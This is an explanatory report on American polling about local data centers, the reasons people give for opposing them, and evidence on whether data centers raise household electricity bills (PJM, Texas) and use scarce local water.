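People who know that a data center is close may answer differently. Boudreau reports that 44% of them blamed industries that use a lot of energy for rising utility costs, compared with 33% of all respondents. But only 8% of the 1,500 people in that poll, or about 120, said they lived close to one, which implies a margin of error of 9 points for that group.

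Opinion of data centers was worse in rural counties where they had caused a public fight. Global Strategy Group found that 46% of voters there viewed data centers unfavorably, compared with 35% nationally. It interviewed 272 people in those counties, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The fights may have turned residents against data centers, but Global Strategy Group's definition of a contested county included places with visible opposition or local restrictions, so some counties were probably chosen because their residents were already hostile.

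## The reasons people give, and whether AI is one of them

In April 2026, Gallup asked people to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a data center in their area. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use. The table combines figures from Gallup's Jones, The Washington Times, Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* and the blogger Andy Masley.

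| Reason for opposing a local data center | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of resources (all kinds) | 50% |
| Use of resources: water | 18% |
| Use of resources: energy | 18% |
| Local quality of life, such as traffic, population growth and other uses for the land | 22% |
| Cost of living (all kinds) | 20% |
| Cost of living: higher utility bills | 15% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
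| Economic impacts | 14% |
| Negative views of AI | 14% |
| Specific concerns about AI | 13% |

Even without the three subcategories, the shares add up to about 150%, so many opponents must have given more than one reason. Supporters' reasons were more alike. Two-thirds mentioned economic benefits, including 55% who mentioned jobs and 13% who mentioned tax revenue. Fewer mentioned anything AI might do for technology or for themselves.

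The University of Virginia also included an open question in its June survey of about 3,200 adults. Supporters' most common words were "jobs", "community" and "future", while opponents' were "water", "resources" and "environment". Democrats used "environment" much more than Republicans did, but "water" and "power" were the most common words in both parties. Supporters and opponents mostly aren't contradicting each other, since someone can accept that a data center would bring jobs and still object to the water it uses.

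### How the question changes the reasons

Worry about electricity prices looks far more common when the pollster brings it up. In June, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,531 people, and 77% said they were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Democrats, Republicans and independents. That figure includes people who were only mildly worried, while Gallup's 15% includes only opponents who mentioned utility bills unprompted.

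Worrying about electricity prices doesn't always lead people to oppose a data center. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of respondents opposed one in their community, so at least 20% worried about prices without opposing one.

Many people also choose electricity when pollsters offer a list of reasons. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people, 58.8% said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind, and 50.4% chose environmental harm such as pollution. Only about 27% chose jobs, and a similar share chose tax revenue. Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site that polls with the company TIPP, asked which single effect would concern people most, and 37% chose higher electricity costs while 21% chose demand on the grid. But two of the six possible answers were about electricity, which probably raised its combined share.

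Offering people a list can also bring out reasons that few would volunteer. In Milltown Partners' May poll, according to Bove, 67% of voters pointed to rising energy bills, about half were concerned about the local environment, and 59% objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to companies.

Environmental concern is also widespread. In September 2025, a poll by the AP-NORC research center and the University of Chicago found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, and 41% were at least very concerned. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the university's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports that Democrats and Republicans were closer on AI than on any other industry in the poll, though still 13 points apart. A year later, Ramakrishnan and Sanders reported that concern had increased.

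### Community life and electricity prices

People don't always know why they support or oppose a project. A resident may dislike a data center from the start and only later settle on water use as the reason. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking people what effects they expect a data center to have, asking separately whether they would support one, and checking which expectations correlate with support.

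Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, used this method in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025. Respondents predicted how a large facility nearby would affect pollution, electricity prices, economic growth, long-term employment and the community's quality of life. They also said whether they would support four kinds of project nearby. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), published by Harvard's climate institute, the Salata Institute, reports the results.

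Two-thirds of respondents thought a data center would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds expected it to bring long-term jobs, and about as many expected economic growth.

People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That gap might exist because people who expect higher prices also expect more pollution or fewer jobs. When Ansolabehere compared people with similar expectations about everything else, the estimated effect of prices fell to roughly 18 points. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, and the others, including prices, mattered about equally.

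The result is weaker evidence against the importance of bills than it seems. Suppose a resident opposes a data center because they expect higher bills to make life in the town worse. Ansolabehere's analysis would attribute much of that opposition to quality of life, even though expected bills caused it. "Quality of life" is also so broad that expecting it to fall is almost the same as opposing the data center. Only 8% of the sample, or about 80 people, expected lower prices, so a comparison between them and the people who expected higher prices has a margin of error of about 12 points.

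Gallup's March survey fits Ansolabehere's conclusion. Jones reports that 78% of people who worried about the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who didn't, a gap of 26 points. The gap was only 8 points (73% and 65%) for worry about the availability and affordability of energy. Party probably accounts for some of the environmental gap, since Democrats are more likely both to worry about the environment and to oppose data centers. Pew's surveys also fit the conclusion, since criticism of data centers' effect on quality of life nearby grew more in 2026 than criticism of anything else Pew asked about.

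Ansolabehere also concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other big projects. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for e-commerce warehouses, 0.57 for automobile factories and 0.37 for petrochemical plants. That was a fair reading in November 2025, but opinion has changed a great deal since. In August 2026, the consulting group Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, asked about ten kinds of project. Data centers came last, with 26% support, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). Solar farms had 47%, and even power plants and other electrical infrastructure had 35%.

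### What would change people's minds

The University of Virginia asked all respondents who did not already support a local data center to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a one-time tax rebate for all local residents, and to say how large the rebate would have to be to win their support. Half of them wanted $10,000 or more, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. The median rose with household income, from $10,000 among those in households earning less than $75,000 a year to $50,000 among those in households earning more than $150,000.

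The university calculated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is 4% of the $6 billion that a proposed data center in Festus, Missouri, would cost, according to Pluribus News. About 17% of the sample already supported a local data center. If half of the other 83% accepted the payment, support would reach nearly 60%. A developer should not rely on this estimate, because people may ask for more than they would accept when a question describes a negotiation, or name a price for a building that they would still fight if someone proposed it.

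A tax cut had a similar effect in a poll by the Democratic analyst David Shor. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence, reports that 31% supported new AI data centers in their community and 44% opposed them. When the question added a 10% cut in property taxes, 59% supported them and 18% opposed them. The group objects that Shor seems to have made up the 10%. That is a serious problem for predicting support for a real project. It is less of a problem for testing motives, because the answers still show that a large enough personal benefit outweighs many people's objections.

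E&E News reports that a hypothetical $50 increase in respondents' own costs pushed opposition to almost 60% in a Politico poll from early 2026. Respondents clearly care about prices when a question presents the increase as certain.

Putting a data center's resource use in context has much less effect. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey 2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 2,247 registered voters. All of them read estimates of the water and electricity that a Microsoft data center in Iowa used in one month. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or an aluminum smelter. More than 60% were opposed, and the comparisons made little difference.

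The industry often says that people object to data centers' water use because they don't know how much other businesses use. This experiment doesn't support that view, but it isn't a strong test. The comparison to seven golf courses may have reassured some people and alarmed others. Every respondent also read the raw figures, so the experiment can't show what people would have thought without them. With about 750 people in each group, it could have missed an effect of up to about 5 points.

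Many people would accept data centers under stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a July poll in which 42% of registered voters agreed that data centers provide benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29% said the costs outweigh the benefits and communities should limit construction, and 14% said communities should support it. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) adds the 42% to the 29% and reports that 71% want stronger rules or limits. A supporter of construction could just as fairly add the 42% to the 14% and report that 56% see benefits.

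### Whether opponents object to AI itself

People who study the opposition disagree about its cause. Mike Greenfield, who runs Embold Research, told Pluribus News that it is "mostly about energy costs". Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, said of opponents in an interview with Bove, "What they oppose is AI." Vila believes they see stopping data centers as a way to stop AI development.

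Whether opponents object to AI itself matters to developers because a company can pay for its own power or use less water, but no change to the building will satisfy someone who wants less AI. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), the think tank's president, Daniel Castro, argues that data centers are to AI what highways were to the car. That is a strong argument for building them to anyone who wants the United States to lead in AI, but it also gives people who want to slow AI down a reason to block them.

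The October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll shows that many Americans dislike AI. ABC News reports that 57% called it bad for society and 42% called it good, while 50% called it good for themselves and 49% called it bad. Majorities saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) and increasing inequality (54%), and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. Only 13% saw a big chance of AI creating many new jobs. Two-thirds, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI.

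Since 72% opposed a local data center and 57% called AI bad for society, at least 15% of Americans, or about a fifth of the opponents, must oppose a local data center without calling AI bad. At least 29% of Americans, or two-fifths of the opponents, hold both views. If separate halves of the sample answered the two questions, sampling error could move these minimums by a few points. The poll doesn't show how many people who hold both views oppose data centers because of AI.

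Groups that are more negative about AI also tend to be more opposed to data centers. In the October poll, Democrats were the most negative about both and Republicans the least. *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) found the same pattern by party and by type of area in a June poll of Texans.

| Texans | Oppose a data center in their community | Expect AI to harm the economy |
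|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 61% |
| Independents | 62% | 47% |
| Republicans | 44% | 40% |
| Rural | 62% | 55% |
| Suburban | 60% | 54% |
| Urban | 45% | 36% |

Despite the striking match, the rural Texans who oppose data centers are not necessarily the ones who are pessimistic about AI. Anywhere from 17% to 55% of rural Texans could hold both views. Rural residents may also oppose data centers because companies want to build them in rural areas, and be pessimistic about AI for unrelated reasons. Henson notes that the poll did not ask people why they opposed data centers.

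In a Milltown Partners survey, individuals' views of AI and large technology companies predicted their opposition better than whether they lived near a data center, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center* (2026). That counts against the idea that people simply don't want a data center near their homes, though proximity was unlikely to predict much because many people don't know whether they live near one. A harder test would be whether views of AI also predict opposition better than the belief that a data center will raise bills or use up water.

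*Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), a continuing series of surveys by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The institute concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge the whole AI industry when they evaluate a data center. Its summary does not give the size of the differences. Randomization makes the groups of respondents similar, but a data center still differs from a landfill in its power use, jobs and news coverage as well as its connection to AI, and any of those could affect the answers.

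Masley makes the fullest case that opponents' stated objections to data centers are their real reasons. In Gallup's open question, 14% of opponents expressed negative views of AI and 13% had specific concerns about it. The categories may overlap, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI, and most did not. Masley also argues that opponents aren't using data centers to punish technology companies, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft are popular and so are Amazon's warehouses. Warehouses also had the highest score of the four projects in Ansolabehere's survey. But Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters consider Big Tech a greater threat to the country than big government, up from 35% in 2019. Masley replies that almost any industry would poll badly with "big" in front of its name.

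Masley thinks that advanced AI could be very dangerous but that many claims about data centers' local harms are wrong, and admits that this explanation of the opposition is convenient. Masley withdrew one argument, apparently based on the Rainey Center's finding about recycled water, after a reader pointed out that the 31 points counted people who became more supportive, not people who changed sides.

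Gallup's figures probably understate how much people's views of AI influence their opposition to data centers. Someone who sees no benefit in AI has less reason to put up with a noisy data center, and may be quicker to believe that it will drain the local wells. If asked for a reason, that person would naturally mention the wells rather than AI.

Annenberg's surveys are harder to reconcile with the view that AI is the main cause, because local opposition rose 12 points between spring and summer while views of AI held steady. AI could still be part of the explanation if people who already disliked it connected it with data centers for the first time. In the summer survey, 61% opposed a local data center but only 39% expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, so more than a third of opponents must have had a neutral, mixed or positive view of that effect, or no view.

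The Annenberg Public Policy Center also compared people by how much they use AI. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users. If views of AI strongly affected opposition, nonusers should have been much more opposed.

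The 4-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 9 points, based on their sizes, so the true difference could be as large as 13 points. In that case, views of AI could still matter a great deal. Heavy users may also be younger, and because young adults are especially opposed to data centers, the age difference could hide an effect of liking AI. In December 2025, Clark and Halsey found that people who used AI at least moderately were about 20% more supportive of data centers than other voters. Perhaps AI users have since turned against data centers along with everyone else.

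CNBC's October poll seems to show clearly that some people want AI but not data centers. According to Political Wire, 55% of MAGA supporters in the poll wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of home, so at least 26% of MAGA supporters wanted AI development to continue but would not support a data center nearby.

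Not supporting a data center is different from opposing one, however, and only 40% of MAGA supporters opposed one nearby. All of them could have come from the 45% who wanted a pause in AI development or gave no clear preference. That is very unlikely, but the published figures do not prove that any MAGA supporter both wanted AI development to continue and opposed a nearby data center. CNBC could settle the question by separately publishing the data center answers of the 55% who wanted development to continue.

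### A survey that would separate the two motives

To separate dislike of AI from dislike of the building, a pollster would have to vary the data center's purpose and its local effects independently. Change Research's wording test did not do this. It mentioned AI to only some voters, but the others could still picture the same kind of AI data center. Asking separately about "AI" and "traditional" data centers has a different flaw. Masley points out that people may reasonably assume the AI version is much larger.

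A better survey would randomly assign each respondent to one of four descriptions of the same building, all giving the same size, site and power demand.

| | Household bills rise by a stated amount | A binding contract prevents any rise in bills |
|---|---|---|
| The building trains AI models | Version A | Version B |
| The building stores hospital and bank records | Version C | Version D |

If opponents object mainly to AI, opposition should be much higher in A and B than in C and D. If they object mainly to higher bills, it should be much higher in A and C than in B and D. Let *A* to *D* be the share opposed in each version. The average effects are

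effect of AI = ((*A* − *C*) + (*B* − *D*)) / 2

effect of bills = ((*A* − *B*) + (*C* − *D*)) / 2

With about 3,100 respondents, roughly as many as in the University of Virginia's June survey, the pollster would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of either kind. Comparing *A* − *B* with *C* − *D* would show whether people tolerate higher bills less when the building serves AI, but detecting a 5-point difference between the two would take about four times as many respondents. Similar experiments could test water use and noise.

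The pollster would also need to ask whether respondents believed the description. Someone who distrusts technology companies may assume that bills will rise whatever the contract says, or that a company will eventually use any large data center for AI. If many people think that way, the experiment would underestimate both motives. Their distrust would also be a problem for developers, who could not win them over by promising to protect ratepayers.

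## Whether data centers raise household electricity bills

Most Americans worry about electricity prices, but whether data centers have raised a household's bill depends mostly on where the household is. Nationally, data centers seem to have had no effect on household electricity prices through 2024, or to have lowered them slightly. Since 2025, they have pushed up costs in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Demand in that region is growing faster than companies can build power plants.

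### How a new data center changes the price

Households pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour (kWh), the amount a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. Part of the price covers the energy itself. Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant running generally sets the price for everyone. If a data center's demand requires a costlier plant, utilities that buy power for households therefore pay more too.

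Customers also pay power plants to be available at times of peak demand, whether or not they run. PJM buys this availability, called capacity, at auctions normally held three years in advance. If the demand forecast rises and the supply of plants doesn't, the auction price goes up.

A large data center may also need new high-voltage lines and substations. The utility builds them and recovers the cost, plus a return for its investors, over many years. Regulators decide how to divide that cost among customers. Texas, for example, divides transmission costs according to how much power each customer uses at the four summer peaks in demand. A customer that uses less power at those times pays less, and the others make up the difference.

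A data center can also lower bills. Existing plants, poles and wires cost about the same no matter how much electricity customers use, so a new customer that helps pay for them leaves less for everyone else to pay.

### A worked example

Suppose a utility sells 20 billion kWh a year, has annual fixed costs of $2 billion and spends 4 cents on energy for each kWh. Fixed costs add 10 cents per kWh, so the price is 14 cents, and a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year pays $1,400.

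A 500-megawatt data center then opens. (A megawatt is one million watts.) Running at about 90% of full power, it uses some 4 billion kWh a year. It pays for its own energy and contributes $200 million a year toward fixed costs. That is 5 cents per kWh, half the household rate, because it connects directly to the high-voltage grid and doesn't use the wires that run through neighborhoods. The household's bill is now

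10,000 × (*e* + (*F* + *N* − *R*)/*S*)

where *e* is the energy cost per kWh, *F* is the existing fixed costs, *N* is the yearly cost of anything the utility builds for the data center, *R* is the data center's payment toward fixed costs, and *S* is the number of kWh sold to everyone else.

If the utility has spare capacity, *N* is zero. If it has to spend $3 billion on new plant and lines, and each dollar invested costs customers 10 cents a year, *N* is $300 million.

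| Case | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|
| No data center | $1,400 |
| Spare capacity, data center pays $200 million | $1,300 |
| New plant, data center pays $200 million | $1,450 |
| New plant, data center pays the full $300 million | $1,400 |
| New plant, data center never opens and pays nothing | $1,550 |
| New plant, data center pays $300 million, energy cost rises by half a cent | $1,450 |

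If the energy cost stays the same, the household's bill falls whenever the data center pays the utility more than the utility spends on it. The increase in the last row is harder for a regulator to fix. The data center has paid for everything built for it, but the household still pays $50 more because energy has become more expensive for everyone.

### National evidence through 2024

Average electricity prices have risen only 3% since 2019 after adjusting for inflation, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding reported by the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). Most of that increase came between 2024 and 2025, when prices rose 2.6%. Household prices have risen somewhat faster than business prices, increasing 33% since 2019 before adjusting for inflation.

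Data centers' electricity use more than doubled in the five years to 2024, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). Companies may choose states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so steady prices don't prove that data centers had no effect. That choice would make data centers appear to lower prices even if they didn't affect them.

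To get around this problem, Watten and colleagues used the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centers tend to follow the cables. The planners could not have been reacting to modern electricity prices. So if states with more planned highway later had lower prices, after allowing for population and economic output, data centers may be the reason.

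The paper reports that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 12.1%. The underlying coefficient implies a reduction of about 2.4% for an exact doubling. The effect was half as large for 2019 to 2024. A separate test showed no immediate effect, which could mean savings take years to appear.

The highway plan never changes, so the paper could not use it to compare each state with itself over time. States with long highways might have cheap electricity for other reasons, such as plenty of land for wind farms. A simple comparison within states gave an effect only a tenth as large. The paper is therefore good evidence that data centers did not cause a large national increase through 2024, but weaker evidence that they caused a decrease. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*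 (2026), a consulting firm's review, however, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase across some counties after their first data center arrived.

Growth in electricity demand can lower prices. Nebraska, New Mexico and North Dakota added large industrial customers and data centers while their inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell, according to *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. They had cheap wind and solar power to serve the new customers and could spread their fixed costs over more sales. In Virginia, where data centers use over 20% of the electricity, Watten and colleagues found that price increases were close to the national average.

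### PJM since 2025

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), published by the Illinois consumer group Citizens Utility Board. Monitoring Analytics, an independent market monitor, estimates data centers' share of the cost by recalculating the auctions without them. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion to data centers, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total for the last four auctions.

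Data centers have such a large effect because the auction sets one price for all buyers. Suppose customers buy 100 units of capacity at $100 each. A data center then needs 5 more units, and the price rises to $150. The data center pays the full $750 for its own capacity, but the cost to everyone else rises by $5,000, from $10,000 to $15,000.

The monitor's $6.3 billion includes what data centers will pay for their own capacity, so other customers will not pay all of it. The forecast behind the latest auction included about 21.5 gigawatts of data centers (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, gives PJM's forecast that peak demand will grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. Data centers would then be about an eighth of demand in 2028. If they pay an eighth of the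 auction's total cost, or about $2 billion, other businesses and households would pay a little over $4 billion of the $6.3 billion. The Citizens Utility Board therefore overstates the case in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) when it says data centers have cost consumers $29.4 billion.

But other customers will pay more than this estimate if companies don't build all the data centers in the forecast. In the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in data center costs was for facilities that did not yet exist, according to Utility Dive.

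Households start paying these costs when the year covered by the auction begins, so they have not yet paid for the two latest auctions, which apply from June 2027 and June 2028. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour. Monitoring Analytics calculated that it would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity prices, so data centers raised the wholesale cost by 10.7%, or 1.1 cents per kWh. If a utility passed on that average increase in full, a household using 10,000 kWh a year would pay about $110 more a year.

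Data centers' effect on capacity prices explains less than a third of the recent increase in wholesale costs, which were $76.16 a year earlier. Most of the increase came from energy, and January 2026 was especially expensive. Data centers may also account for some of the energy increase, but the monitor's estimate excludes whatever they add to energy and transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026).

Rutgers researchers spent a year studying whether data centers were raising household bills in New Jersey, which is part of PJM, and concluded "mostly not yet" (Tuvel, 2026, *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*). The market monitor's figures suggest a less reassuring answer for customers who pay PJM's capacity prices, but timing may explain part of the difference, since much of the cost has yet to arrive.

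### Texas in 2030

The best estimate of how further data center growth could affect household bills comes from a model of the Texas grid. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), from Oregon State University and a national laboratory, simulated the effect of 371 announced data center projects that would together need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Existing demand on the grid varies between 35 and 85 gigawatts. They let the model add power plants, batteries and transmission lines at the lowest cost, then calculated prices from May to October.

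In the main case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and transmission charges the rest. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh depending on which past year's weather the model used.

Companies may never build many of the announced projects. But even with a quarter of the capacity, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for the full capacity. The model leaves out winter and assumes that planners can foresee demand perfectly, and Zhou and colleagues say their results are not forecasts of actual bills.

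### Why the results differ

| Source | Place and period | Costs counted | Effect of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | U.S. states, 2015–2024 | Everything in the average household price | 3.5% decrease when capacity doubles |
| Monitoring Analytics | PJM, first half of 2026 | Capacity only | 1.1 cents per kWh increase in wholesale costs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, summer 2030 (model) | Wholesale energy and transmission | 1.64 cents per kWh increase in the main case |

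The first two results are compatible. The national study ends in 2024, before the first expensive PJM auction took effect in June 2025, and its average includes states that had spare capacity or could build it cheaply. The monitor studied a region that was running short of capacity. PJM's December 2025 auction bought 6,517 megawatts less than the grid's reliability standard requires. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to a surge in data centers combined with global supply-chain problems.

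The studies also cover different costs, and neither the monitor's figure nor the Texas estimate measures data centers' total effect on bills. The monitor's figure leaves out any savings from spreading the cost of wires over more electricity sales, and the Texas estimate includes only wholesale prices and new transmission.

Watten and colleagues argue that if a utility can build freely, growth in demand should lower average prices when serving one more unit, including the plant needed to keep the grid reliable, costs less than the current average. They think this was true nearly everywhere in the past, but warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar could reverse it. *Caught in the Current* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, similarly finds that growth in demand has coincided with lower prices nationally,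 but that proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM.

### The industry's case and the consumer advocates' reply

Supporters of construction argue that data centers are good customers for utilities because they buy a lot of power around the clock and help pay for a grid that households need anyway. They can add that bills were already rising for other reasons. California's average electricity price rose nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, even though the state added few data centers for its size. E3 argues that any fair account of rising prices has to consider several causes.

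There is also a good argument against blaming data centers for all of PJM's shortage. Because the auction sets a single price, removing 21 gigawatts of any other demand, such as air conditioning, would also have lowered it. Data centers need power plants, but they did not cause the supply-chain and other problems that slow their construction. On this view, the answer is to build more plants, and turning away customers only hides the shortage.

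Consumer advocates reply that data centers are the new source of demand. Air conditioning was already part of the demand PJM had planned for. The American Public Power Association quotes the monitor's conclusion that the tight market was "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers". In comments to PJM, the Joint Consumer Advocates objected to charging utilities that serve no data centers for capacity that data centers need.

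The advocates have the better argument about who should pay, because households have no say in how fast technology companies expand, and the companies can sign contracts for new power plants. But the industry is right that data centers do not have to raise bills where utilities can build plants and lines cheaply enough.

### How the remedies work

The most common remedy is a large-load tariff, a separate set of prices and contract terms for very large electricity users. It can charge a data center for the power lines and plants that serve it, require a long-term contract and set a minimum payment. Watten and colleagues name Kansas, Michigan and Delaware among the states that have sought such commitments.

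A minimum payment protects other customers if a data center opens late, uses less power than planned or never opens. In the worked example, the household's bill rose to $1,550 when the utility built a plant for a data center that never opened. If the contract had required the company to pay 80% of the $300 million, the bill would have been $1,430. The protection depends on the company's ability to pay, so a utility may also ask for a deposit or other security.

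A tariff cannot stop a data center from raising the wholesale price. In the Texas model, data centers pay about $0.8 billion of the $2.7 billion yearly cost of new transmission. Even if they paid all of it, households would still pay 1.12 cents more per kWh for energy. The rule for dividing transmission costs has a smaller effect. Leaving data centers out of the calculation raised the total increase for households from 1.64 to 1.87 cents per kWh.

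Data centers that supply their own power can reduce the wholesale effect as well. When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants beside the data centers, the increase for households fell to 0.92 cents. The benefit depends on the plants being new, because a data center that contracts with an existing plant takes that supply from other customers, who then have to replace it.

PJM proposed a version of this remedy in August 2026. Under the plan, new customers of 50 megawatts or more could arrange their own capacity. If they didn't, PJM could cut their power during heat waves and cold snaps starting in June 2027, before taking other pre-emergency measures. PJM would also stop buying capacity for these customers, which should lower the auction price for everyone else. Chilsen welcomed the plan but noted that it needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and that states would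 have to decide who pays to compensate data centers for the power cuts.

The market monitor would go further and take all data centers out of the regular auction. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026) recommends that data centers build their own generation or buy capacity for 15 years in a separate auction. In the earlier example with 100 units, the other customers would keep paying $100 each, and the data center would pay whatever its 5 units cost.

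On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies also pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, says in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that they cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. The companies' bills do not include the extra amount that other customers pay because the auction price went up. Bowring argues that a separate auction would help the companies too, by giving them a reliable supply and a way to keep their pledge.

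### Whether the remedies protect households

Most of the remedies are new, so little direct evidence exists so far on whether they work. Data centers still raised the cost of PJM's next auction, held four months after the pledge, by $6.3 billion. Another Columbia review, the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, concludes that future prices will depend heavily on how well regulators, utilities and companies carry out the protections.

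Watten and colleagues found that when a state's businesses and factories bought 10% more electricity between 2014 and 2024, households tended to pay about 1% less for the same amount of electricity. This is some evidence that utilities did not routinely make households subsidize large customers, which would more likely have raised households' costs. But the finding is only a correlation, and most of that growth did not involve single customers as large as today's data centers.

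Consumer advocates have asked PJM to act before its new rules have had time to work. *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), an August letter from Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, asked PJM to prevent excessive prices in its next auction. PJM was introducing stricter checks on forecasts of large customers' demand, but it usually finishes a new forecast in February, and the auction was planned for December. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, state advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily.

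The Maryland letter also mentioned that local approval for data centers was becoming harder to get, so local opposition may have some effect on bills. Sherman notes that a community that blocks a data center still shares the cost of those built elsewhere, because utilities spread delivery costs over their whole territory and capacity auctions cover many states. But if enough communities refuse, PJM will have to forecast less demand and buy less capacity, and households across the region should pay less.

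## Water, noise, jobs and tax revenue in the host community

A data center can bring its host county a lot of tax revenue but usually creates few permanent jobs. Its effects on neighbors, such as noise and water use, depend mostly on how the company cools and powers the building. All these effects are more local than changes in electricity prices, which a whole grid region shares, so similar data centers can be worthwhile for one county but not for another.

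### Water

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kWh of heat, so a data center that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 liters for every kWh its computers used. Dry cooling uses fans and outside air instead, and needs almost no water but more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites company disclosures that water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones.

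Developers often describe their cooling as "closed-loop". The loop reuses the same water to carry heat away from the chips, but dry or evaporative cooling must still move that heat outdoors. One closed-loop data center in the study has reserved 8 million gallons of water a day because it will rely on evaporation in the hottest weather.

In 2024, data centers at 12 companies evaporated an average of 0.06 to 1.36 liters of water per kWh of computing, depending on the company. Data centers evaporate about three-quarters of the water they draw and return the rest as wastewater. The table applies the evaporation range to a data center whose computers use 100 megawatts around the clock, or 2.4 million kWh a day. It assumes a person uses 80 gallons a day at home and a farm irrigates with one foot of water a year.

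| | Lowest company average | Highest company average |
|---|---|---|
| Water drawn per day | 51,000 gallons | 1.15 million gallons |
| People who use as much at home | about 630 | about 14,400 |
| Farmland that needs as much irrigation | about 57 acres | about 1,290 acres |

These are yearly averages, but a water system has to meet demand on the hottest day, when data centers often draw six times their average. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of computing with evaporative cooling needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000 people, has 0.65 million gallons a day in reserve for new industrial users, enough only for a data center near the bottom of that range.

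A company can pay for more water capacity. In one Wisconsin town, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer over $100 million. But finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years.

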